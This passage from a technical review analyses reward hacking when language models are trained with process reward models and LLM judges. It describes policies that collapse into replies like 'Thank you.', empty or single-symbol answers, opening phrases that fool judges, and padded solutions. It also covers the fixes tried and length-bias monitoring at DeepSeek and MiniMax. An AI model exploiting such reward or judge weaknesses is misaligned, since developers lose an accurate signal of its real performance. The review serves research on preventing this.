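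The AIME runs don't show whether the minimum rule can harm a policy that solves problems well. Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the minimum rule, using the same MATH problems and 8,192-token limit as in their summed-score runs that collapsed. They used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Their version of the rule also decides which steps get the credit. Suppose that step w has the lowest score. Then the return credited to step k is

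G_k = s_w for k ≤ w

G_k = 0 for k > w

The steps before w get the low score because they led the policy to its worst step. The steps after w get nothing because they could no longer change the minimum. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate this with a weighted sum, in which each step counts as

s*_k = s_k · exp(−s_k / T) / [exp(−s_1 / T) + … + exp(−s_K / T)]

With T = 0.1, a step that scores 0.5 lower than another gets about 150 times the other step's weight, so the lowest score makes up nearly all of the total. In the nine-step response where summing had favoured planning over solving, this method (illustrated with T = 1) makes all nine advantages negative, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

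Training then remained stable for more than 200 steps without an answer key. The paper reports an average of 49.3 per cent over five benchmarks, against 48.3 for a policy trained on the answer key alone and 39.5 before training. But the five scores it lists for the PRM run average 48.3, so the two methods tied. That is a good result for a PRM. However, the figures come from the best saved checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened later in training.

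At step 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM's reward went up. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether another will follow. A polite opening is harmless if a solution comes next, but the PRM can't detect that the solution is missing. The exploit closely resembles the one in the AIME run with the Qwen PRM, but the damage is clear here because this policy had been solving nearly half of its test problems. Cheng and colleagues saw this hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

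Scoring a solution by its weakest step also left room for hacking through the baseline, which training subtracts from a return to get an advantage. One baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to write each solution as one very long step. They replaced it with a per-token baseline.

Adding the answer key for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse into empty replies. A likely reason is that the policy has no way to identify the about 800 problems with a key, so writing "Thank you." everywhere would lose reward on those. The mixed run also had the highest average, 53.3 per cent, but almost all of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, on which it scored 82.5 per cent and both other runs scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed run averaged 46.0, the PRM-only run 45.4 and the key-only run 45.3. The added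 answers made training more stable, but it's less clear that they made the policy better at mathematics.

A partial answer key does not always prevent collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a Qwen2.5-7B run that also used answer-key rewards, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started to produce long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers. These solutions passed the answer check, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. The collapse took only five updates.

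### Step scores that depend on a correct answer

In the mixed runs, a response with a wrong answer could still earn a high PRM score. A stricter design counts the step scores only when the answer is correct.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, apply such a gate to questions about long collections of documents. Answering one means following a chain of eight links through as many as 128,000 tokens of text. Their step score comes from a simple count, with no PRM: it is the share of the people, places and other entities on the chain that the response mentions. A policy could easily inflate this by listing every name in the documents. The reward is therefore

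r = 0.7 + 0.3 · (entity score) for a right answer

r = 0 for a wrong answer

where the entity score is relative to the highest in the group. A language model judges whether the answer is right, so the gate is only as reliable as that judge.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model, with responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The trained model averaged 59.0 over five benchmarks, compared with 53.7 when trained on correctness alone and 53.3 before training. The advantage over correctness alone was smaller on two other models, at 0.9 points with 8 billion parameters and 1.4 points with 30 billion. These comparisons measure what the entity score added, not how much hacking the gate prevented.

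The gate gives wrong answers no reward, but a policy can still raise its reward by including more names in its right answers. GRPO can make this incentive stronger than the weight of 0.3 suggests. Suppose all eight responses in a group are right, seven with an entity score of 0.9 and one with 1.0. Their rewards are 0.97 and 1.00. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, exactly as if the eighth response had been the only right one. As the policy improves, more of its groups will contain only right answers, separated only by their entity scores. Liu and colleagues list a related design for programming, Posterior-GRPO, in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code.

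Agrawal and colleagues place the gate the other way round and use a PRM only when all eight responses are wrong. If at least one response is right and one wrong, the answer key alone decides the update. Their experiments show what happened without a gate as well. The ungated reward was the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM from the AIME collapse. Like the minimum, this product can't rise when the policy adds a step. The 1.5B policy trained with no KL penalty and outputs of at most 512 tokens, and the 7B policy with outputs of at most 2,048. Accuracy, in per cent:

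| Reward | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 92.33 | 61.67 |
| PRM product only | 31.16 | 14.20 | 92.00 | 61.00 |
| Correctness, with PRM product when all fail | 71.00 | 39.60 | – | – |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 92.33 | 62.33 |

At 1.5B, the policy trained with the PRM scored 40 points lower on GSM8K than the one trained with the answer key, and the gate recovered those points. Gupta and Joshi describe this as a fall from 71.11 to 31.16, but the figures come from two separate runs, not one policy getting worse. At 7B, the PRM did almost no harm. That might be because of the model's size, but the larger policy was also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

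Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 MATH problems that the 1.5B policy still failed in every attempt after one epoch of ordinary GRPO. When they trained on these alone, the policy scored 64.52 per cent on GSM8K with the product reward and 49.43 per cent with the correctness reward. So the same PRM reward can be far worse or clearly better than the correctness reward, depending on the training problems. The policy rarely earns the correctness reward on such hard problems, so the PRM is almost the only source of guidance.

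Hacking still occurred on the hard problems. The PRM's reward rose quickly while the correctness reward stayed almost flat. Wrong answers with high PRM scores tended to be longer, in words and in steps, than wrong answers with low scores. The product doesn't reward length, so this bias must come from the PRM's own scores, which were higher for verbose and neatly structured solutions. Changing the formula removes the arithmetic incentive to pad solutions, but not any bias toward long solutions that the PRM learned from its training data.

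VeriGate adds step-level credit to the gated method. In a group with no right answer, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, and training compares that sum with the average over all steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that these advantages do not change if a bias shifts or scales all the sums equally. The proof doesn't cover a single padded response in a group of shorter ones, which is the case that made summed scores easy to hack.

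The gate therefore provides much of the protection. Without it, VeriGate's accuracy fell from 72.10 to 67.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 27.71 to 7.23 per cent on AMC, a set of competition problems. The PRM still has a large influence with the gate in place, because the 1.5B model initially failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of MATH problems. For those problems the PRM can only rank wrong solutions, which helps if it gives higher scores to the ones closer to being right. The reported gain of about 20 per cent over rewarding correctness alone is an average of relative improvements on six benchmarks. The average score rose from 24.8 to 27.8.

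A developer can also phase out the step scores during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, a 2026 paper on agents that edit video, tested a reward that combined the outcome reward with a judge's score for the process, added at a fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward declined. The trained agent failed to finish within its limits in 44.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent for an agent trained on the outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed the problem. The average on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone, and on a fourth type the improvement over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050. The researchers chose those updates after seeing where the first run went wrong, so a different task would probably need its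 own failed run to set the schedule.

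## Answer-checking judges that accept empty responses

Many of the rewards described so far depend on comparing the final answer with a key, and many developers use a judge to make this comparison. In two groups of experiments, policies learned to earn the reward with responses that contained no answer, even though the judge's prompt included the correct answer, which ought to make the task easy and hard to hack.

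### Correct answers that rules reject

Developers turn to judges because rules reject some correct answers, such as "0.5" for "1/2". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two less simple examples, in which a rule-based checker rejected 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key had the equivalent "n choose 4". The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also warns that the checker Math-Verify can misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

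To measure the problem, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics training sets. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. They ran three rule-based checkers on answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was about 99 per cent or higher. Recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, ranged from 78 to 95 per cent. The 86 per cent that the paper highlights is the average recall of the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two averaged 92 and 93 per cent. On general-science questions, recall was only 35 to 58 per cent.

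Rule-based checkers also had lower recall for reasoning models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers have more complicated forms. A rule-based checker therefore tends to withhold reward for some of the policy's rarest successes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which compares one rule-based checker with 13 judges, finds that a strong judge matters most in training when the answers are hard to verify.

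Huang and colleagues combine the two methods. The rules go first, and the judge sees only the answers they reject. The table gives results on two of the four sets, in per cent:

| Check | Precision, DeepScaleR | Recall, DeepScaleR | Precision, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 87.7 |
| Rules + general-purpose 1.5B judge | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 90.3 |
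| Rules + the same judge, fine-tuned | 98.3 | 97.3 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Rules + General-Verifier (1.5B) | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Rules + xVerify (3B) | 99.2 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 95.8 |

With the general-purpose judge, the combined check gained 2.6 points of recall on Skywork-OR1 and lost 3.4 points of precision. These precision figures overstate the judges' accuracy, because the rules had already accepted most of the right answers. On DeepScaleR, about three in ten of the answers that the rules rejected but the general-purpose judge accepted were wrong.

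The combined check still helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. The best checkpoint averaged 57.3 per cent over six benchmarks with rules and the general-purpose judge, and 55.0 per cent with rules alone. But this design does not protect against empty responses, because the judge makes the final decision after the rules correctly reject them.

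### A policy that stopped after its opening words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The run used 30,000 questions and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, with four responses per question, a limit of 1,024 tokens per response and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01.

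The first signs were a drop in response length to below 30 tokens and a surge in KL divergence. Such signs need further investigation because the training record alone cannot show that a checker is accepting wrong answers, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. In 94.26 per cent of cases, its whole response was the same two-word heading announcing a thought process. A dozen similar phrases brought the total above 99 per cent. The judge accepted about 90 per cent of these responses. At that rate, attempting the questions gives a higher average reward only if the policy can answer more than about 90 per cent of them correctly.

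Solutions often begin with such phrases, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop early. Experiments with planted errors directly test whether a policy can reach an error in this way. The result resembles the one-sentence responses that Tiwari and colleagues got with a PRM, but here the judge had a reference answer and still accepted a response that contained no answer to compare with it.

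### False positives across judges

To test whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses with no content, only punctuation, a blank space or a few opening words. They paired each one with questions from five test sets covering mathematics and general knowledge. The prompt for the general-purpose judges told them to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The table shows the share of empty responses each judge accepted and its agreement with human annotators on 500 ordinary responses. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

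| Judge | Agreement with people | Average accepted (%) | Highest accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | – | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

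Developers fine-tuned the last three models to check answers. The highest rate is for the worst combination of response and test set. It matters more for training than the average rate because a policy can converge on whichever response works best.

How closely a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how often it accepts empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as closely as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The agreement test used real attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it hardly covered empty responses.

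A larger judge isn't reliably safer either. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest empty responses, but its agreement was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models combined fairly low false-positive rates with good agreement, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the policy's response. They sometimes saw Claude 4 do this. If large judges do work this way, removing the question from the prompt should help, and on mathematics it did. The rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6 to 0.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on MATH. On the open-domain questions in NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so solving the question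 can't be the whole explanation. Removing the question can also make some answers impossible to judge, and judges of open-ended answers have no reference answer to use instead.

Differences in their prompts may also explain a large disagreement between the two papers. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on 13 kinds of misleading answer, and it accepted only 1.2 per cent on average. Their prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. The two papers also used different misleading answers, but a judge's acceptance rate means little without the prompt.

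### A more accurate judge that failed in training

To improve their general-purpose 1.5B judge, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements of ordinary solutions, all of which agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules rejected, its average precision rose from 68 to 73 per cent and its recall from 49 to 62 per cent.

In training, however, the improved judge did worse. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to give a gold score to the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems. The training reward stayed close to the gold score until about step 450. Then the reward jumped while the gold score fell steeply, and accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with either a single symbol or a long string of meaningless characters.

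The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6 per cent, barely above the 55.0 for rules alone, and that average does not reflect the collapse. The same judge failed on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the scores diverged at about step 400, and the best average was 55.5 per cent, compared with 58.7 for rules. On general-science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. The policy then scored 35.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 41.4 for rules and 36.4 before training.

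GPT-4o was a risky choice for the gold score because Zhao and colleagues found that it can also accept empty responses. It evidently rejected many of them in these runs, because otherwise the scores would not have separated. If it accepted some, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepScaleR run with xVerify, a discriminative judge, meaning it gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. Up to step 550, the training reward never exceeded the gold score by more than 0.004. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9 per cent at step 50 to 21.7 per cent at step 550. This run continued for 100 steps past the point where the other judge failed.

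### Judges that write out their reasoning

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a generative judge, which writes text before its verdict, may be easier to mislead. The first is that a mistake in this text can lead to a wrong verdict. In one of their examples, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a single opening brace. The judge took the missing number from the reference, described the brace as a set containing only 0.3, argued that such a set is equivalent to the number, and accepted the answer. In another example, the judge only copied out a meaningless string before declaring the two answers equivalent.

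The second reason is that a generative judge learns to produce whole passages of text, which gives it more opportunity to pick up misleading associations. A discriminative judge learns only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore superficial features.

The evidence fits the second reason better. The general-purpose judges in the main test by Zhao and colleagues answered only yes or no, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two-thirds of the empty responses, so a direct verdict is clearly not enough to make a judge robust. Results were mixed when Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. The average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent, and its rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8 to 87.6. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, and for LLaMA3-8B the rate on MATH fell from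 85.6 to 42.5. This test changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it can't separate their effects. The judges with the lowest rates in both papers gave direct verdicts, but they also had special training for the task.

The two runs by Huang and colleagues don't isolate the effect of written reasoning either. xVerify is twice the size of the judge that failed, and its developers trained it on different data. General-Verifier also writes out its reasoning, but Huang and colleagues report no hacking with it, and the average on Skywork-OR1 was 60.6 per cent with it and 58.7 per cent with rules.

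It is also unclear whether fine-tuning made the 1.5B judge more vulnerable. Its average acceptance rate on the 13 kinds of misleading answer rose from 12.3 to 18.8 per cent after fine-tuning, but Huang and colleagues also changed the prompt. They added the question and removed the instruction to reject nonsensical answers, and either change could have raised the rate.

The policy didn't hack the original judge, even though that judge accepted bare symbols 23.6 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit this, which seems doubtful because a policy trained from the same base model learned to give the same kind of response to the fine-tuned judge. Perhaps the original judge didn't accept such responses often enough. If a policy earns the reward on about half of its honest attempts, a response with a 24 per cent chance of acceptance is better only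 on problems it rarely solves. The fine-tuned judge accepted bare symbols not much more often, at 29.5 per cent, so its acceptance rate for the particular responses that the policy settled on was probably far higher than that average.

### Retraining on empty responses

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by training a judge on examples of it. They started with the data behind Multi-sub RM, which consists of 160,000 responses, each with a question, a reference answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence, which usually restates the task. They labelled these sentences as wrong, made sure none matched the ten test responses, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data.

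The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1 per cent of the empty responses on average and 2.9 per cent in the worst case. Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training on the task. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model but was trained without the 20,000 fragments, had already reduced the average from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent. The fragments mattered more for the worst case, which was 11.5 per cent for Multi-sub RM.

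The repair did little harm to ordinary judging. The repaired judge's agreement with people was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. It also rejected bare punctuation almost every time, even though its extra training examples were all sentences, so the training generalized at least somewhat beyond those examples.

Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on a fixed list of responses and did not train a policy against it. A policy in training would sample many thousands of responses that are not on the list. For example, Zhao and colleagues mention that they did not cover phrases from the end of a solution that suggest reflection or checking.

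Gupta and Joshi review a test of a similar repair during training. With the original judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The researchers retrained the judge on its own false positives, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. A new search still found responses that the retrained judges sometimes wrongly accepted, though at lower rates than before. The test covered only one pairing of policy and judge, so it doesn't show how long the protection would last against a stronger policy or in a longer run.

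## Reports from DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1

The policies described so far mostly had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most wrote no more than a few thousand tokens per response. Two Chinese developers have described learned rewards in much larger runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers a model with 671 billion parameters and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) covers one with 456 billion parameters and a response limit that rose from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Both developers scored mathematics and code with rules, and used reward models for tasks such as writing. Their reports explain engineering decisions but often leave out the numbers behind them.

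### Rules for the reasoning stage

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with GRPO and no learned reward. A response earned reward for a correct answer or a program that passed its tests, and for putting the reasoning trace and the answer inside the required tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek says it kept both outcome reward models and PRMs out of this training because it had seen policies hack such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining a reward model to keep up would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The reported hacking is consistent with the PRM collapses in smaller runs, but *DeepSeek-R1* presents no data from a reasoning run with a learned reward, so it is unclear which reward models failed, how quickly, or whether a better way of combining step scores would have prevented the failures.

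DeepSeek used a learned judge to prepare some of the data for its final model, R1. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, it sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones for fine-tuning. For some problems, the earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judged correctness by comparing the answer with a reference. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, a bad example enters the data, but this does less harm than in reinforcement learning because the policy can't respond by producing more of whatever the judge accepted.

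### A helpfulness reward model that reads only the summary

To train R1 on general questions, DeepSeek built a helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, instead of human annotators, compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses chosen at random. DeepSeek instructed it to write its own answer first and to count verbosity as a fault, and kept only pairs with a clear average preference.

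DeepSeek also made the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length. The benefit depends on how it matched them, because the usual pairwise loss uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. If both responses in every pair had the same length, a bonus for length would cancel out, and training would neither teach nor remove it. If the lengths matched only on average, the longer response would be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so a bonus for length would rank some pairs wrongly and training would reduce it. DeepSeek describes the match as holding across the whole dataset, which better fits matching on average.

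The reward model scored only the summary that follows the trace, so the policy could not raise its score by making the trace look better. Training could still change the trace because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. When careless reasoning happens to precede an appealing summary, the update reinforces both.

A separate safety reward model scored the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, apparently with the same 8,192-token limit as the helpfulness model. The policy could generate responses four times that long, so the safety model may have scored traces far longer than any in its training data.

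### Higher reward and worse programming

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. It doesn't explain why it chose 400, which is not clearly few enough to avoid the problem. In the much smaller runs by Cheng and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, hacking began after about 270 and 450 steps, respectively, although step counts from such different runs are hard to compare.

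The evidence for the limit is a graph in the appendix. In the graph, the helpfulness reward rises as training continues, while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. The accompanying text doesn't give the size of the fall or the number of runs.

DeepSeek may be right to blame biases in the reward model, but programming is an odd gold score for a reward model that learned from non-reasoning questions and should measure helpfulness. The policy could have become more helpful while losing some programming skill, which can happen whenever a model trains on a different kind of task. To tell the two explanations apart, DeepSeek would have needed a run with the same prompts and a different reward, or human ratings of the answers as the reward rose.

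The report also gives results from before and after the whole second stage:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

With the limit in place, programming performance did not get worse over the whole stage. But the first 1,300 steps used no preference rewards, and the table has no results from the point where those rewards began, so the last 400 steps could have undone part of an earlier gain.

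The largest gains are on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, where a language model compares responses. DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark responses, but gains from exploiting an error that both judges share would still look like progress. DeepSeek showed the benchmark judges only the final summary of each response, to limit the effect of length.

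AlpacaEval's correction for length is imperfect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that one model's corrected win rate moved between 23 and 29 per cent when only the requested length changed. That six-point range is far smaller than R1's gain of 25.5 points. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, gives more independent evidence. In January 2025, R1 shared first place there after a correction for style, so people did like the final model, though the ranking doesn't measure how much the reward model contributed.

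### Earlier work on length bias

MiniMax's main problem was length bias, the tendency of a reward model to score longer responses higher regardless of quality. Tiwari and colleagues credit two 2023 papers, one by Shen and colleagues and one by Singhal and colleagues, with documenting this bias in outcome reward models.

Researchers have since tried to remove the length bias in several ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a reward model by Chen and colleagues (2024) with two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The second output kept most of the model's accuracy on preferences, and policies trained with this method gave better responses at the same length. A different method estimates how scores rise with length and corrects them without retraining. It assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, which is doubtful for reasoning, since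 a hard problem can need a long solution. *Reward Bias Substitution* itself argues that removing a single bias redirects the policy towards others.

Recent reward models still tend to give longer responses higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward, including in models whose training was supposed to prevent length bias. A further correction did not lower these overall correlations, and one rose from 0.37 to 0.44. These correlations overstate the bias if the longer responses were also better.

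PRMs seem less sensitive to wordiness. When Tiwari and colleagues added or removed redundant language, the scores of both 7B PRMs changed by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. They suggest that these PRMs largely avoid the length and style biases of outcome reward models. Yet one of these PRMs gave higher scores to longer wrong answers in Agrawal and colleagues' runs, where the policy could add whole steps as well as extra words.

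### Why MiniMax's offline checks fell short

MiniMax used a generative reward model as a judge for about 25,000 general tasks. When a task had a known answer that rules could not check reliably, the judge graded the response on a five-point scale. For open-ended tasks, it compared the response with a reference answer and scored it −1 if worse, 0 if similar and 1 if better.

Before training, MiniMax tested the judge against human annotations. It also had the judge pick the best of N responses on tasks with known answers. It compared the result with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N responses is right. To reduce other biases, it used repeated blind judgements and switched the order of the responses.

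The judge still favoured long outputs over concise ones that might have been better. MiniMax tried to prevent this by varying the length and quality of the training data, adding adversarial examples and changing the judge's architecture, but length bias often still appeared during reinforcement learning. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't explain where the bias came from or why the offline checks missed it.

One likely reason is that a biased reward model can still rank ordinary responses correctly, as *Reward Bias Substitution* points out. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens to a response's true quality. A 500-token answer with a quality of 2 scores 2.5, and a 600-token answer with a quality of 1 scores 1.6. The reward model ranks the two correctly, so it passes a test on this pair. But if the policy pads the worse answer to 2,600 tokens, that answer scores 3.6 and beats the better one.

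The same paper cites a similar result by Park and colleagues (2024) for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward implied by the trained policy correlated only weakly with response length on the original kind of data, but substantially on the policy's own responses. An offline test uses responses that exist before training, so it can miss a bias that matters only once responses get longer.

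### Monitoring length during training

MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training. Longer responses alone don't indicate hacking, since R1-Zero's traces grew under rule-based rewards as its accuracy improved, and the training algorithm can also lengthen responses. MiniMax looked for cases where outputs grew disproportionately and the judge's reward increased without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. When it found this pattern, it recalibrated the judge immediately, although this required the kind of extra resources that DeepSeek had wanted to avoid using.

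*MiniMax-M1* omits several details that another developer would need. It doesn't define the metrics or the threshold for stepping in, or say whether recalibration meant retraining the judge or changing its prompt. It also doesn't explain how to measure success in creative writing, where the judge's score is the main available measure. Without a separate gold score for those tasks, the monitor can't distinguish a longer and better story from a padded one.

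MiniMax also used reward shaping, value clipping and normalization to make training less sensitive to extreme scores caused by features such as length. Clipping limits how large a score can get, but the judge's scores are already limited to −1, 0 and 1. Clipping could matter more if MiniMax combined these scores with other rewards, but the report doesn't specify whether it did. Normalization can even increase the effect of length. MiniMax's training algorithm uses the same group-relative advantage as GRPO, so if a padded response scores higher than the rest of its group and the others tie, normalization magnifies its lead.

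Other parts of the training also limited length. MiniMax used a length penalty from DAPO and stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign of repetition. It began with rule-rewarded tasks and gradually mixed in general tasks. Without an ablation, we can't tell how much the monitoring added to these measures.

Two smaller studies include the kind of comparison that MiniMax omits. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen models to imitate human examples. The reward came from a discriminator, a model that learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from the human examples. One run kept the discriminator fixed, and the other updated it as the policy changed. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) kept the reward model unchanged and rescaled the rewards within each GRPO group. The table gives average response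 lengths in tokens. The first study's lengths are from the start and end of training, and the second's are from the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark before and after training.

| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, fixed reward | 574 | 1,480 |
| Imitation, refitted reward | 553 | 648 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled rewards | 1,171 | 1,178 |

The imitation runs support MiniMax's decision to update the reward during training. Refitting was enough to prevent the growth, even though the discriminator could still use length as a feature in both runs. But this is a single matched pair of runs, and the task makes refitting unusually easy. Refitting the discriminator requires only labels for which outputs came from people, whereas refitting MiniMax's judge requires someone to decide whether a long response is actually better.

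Rescaling achieved a similar result without changing the reward model. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers stayed almost the same length. They grew at first and then shrank, whereas under ordinary GRPO they kept growing. The reported improvement in quality was at least comparable to that from ordinary GRPO, so the roughly thousand extra tokens in the ordinary run seem to have added little.

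DeepSeek and MiniMax could have run tests like these on smaller models. DeepSeek used a 7B model to test a reward that discourages mixing languages, and MiniMax used a 32B model to compare its training algorithm with two others. Neither reports such a test for its measures against reward hacking, or says whether the results would hold with a different random seed. Repeating the full runs would have been expensive, since MiniMax puts the GPU rental cost of one at about $0.53 million.

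### What the developers did next

For tasks that rules can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces reward models that output a single number with a judge guided by rubrics. The policy is its own judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no error rates. Because both roles share one network, an update that makes the policy write a certain kind of response might also make it rate that kind more highly.

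DeepSeek trained each of DeepSeek-V4's three reasoning-effort settings with its own length penalty and context window. It also replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes responses and learns to match the token probabilities that teacher models assign to them. The final model no longer trains directly on rewards in that stage, but it could still learn habits that its teachers picked up from faulty rewards.

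MiniMax's next report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes agents that can take thousands of actions over up to 192,000 tokens. Their reward combines performance with a process reward and a bonus for finishing quickly. The process reward penalises mixed languages and badly formatted tool calls, and rewards well-structured intermediate reasoning. Training credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so extra steps with positive process rewards could increase the credited reward, as they did in the padded solutions. The speed bonus discourages this, but MiniMax doesn't give the weights of the two terms.

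For role-play, MiniMax trained on feedback from users of its products and monitored entropy to limit reward hacking. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A sharp fall can indicate that the policy has settled on a few stock replies, but entropy can stay high if the policy pads its replies with varied text.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from another developer, describes an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. The agent was trained with PPO on scores from a rubric judge. The paper presents the steady rise in training reward as evidence that the agent is optimising its policy effectively, but the reward would also rise if the agent were exploiting the judge, so this evidence can't rule out hacking.

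## Judges of open-ended answers

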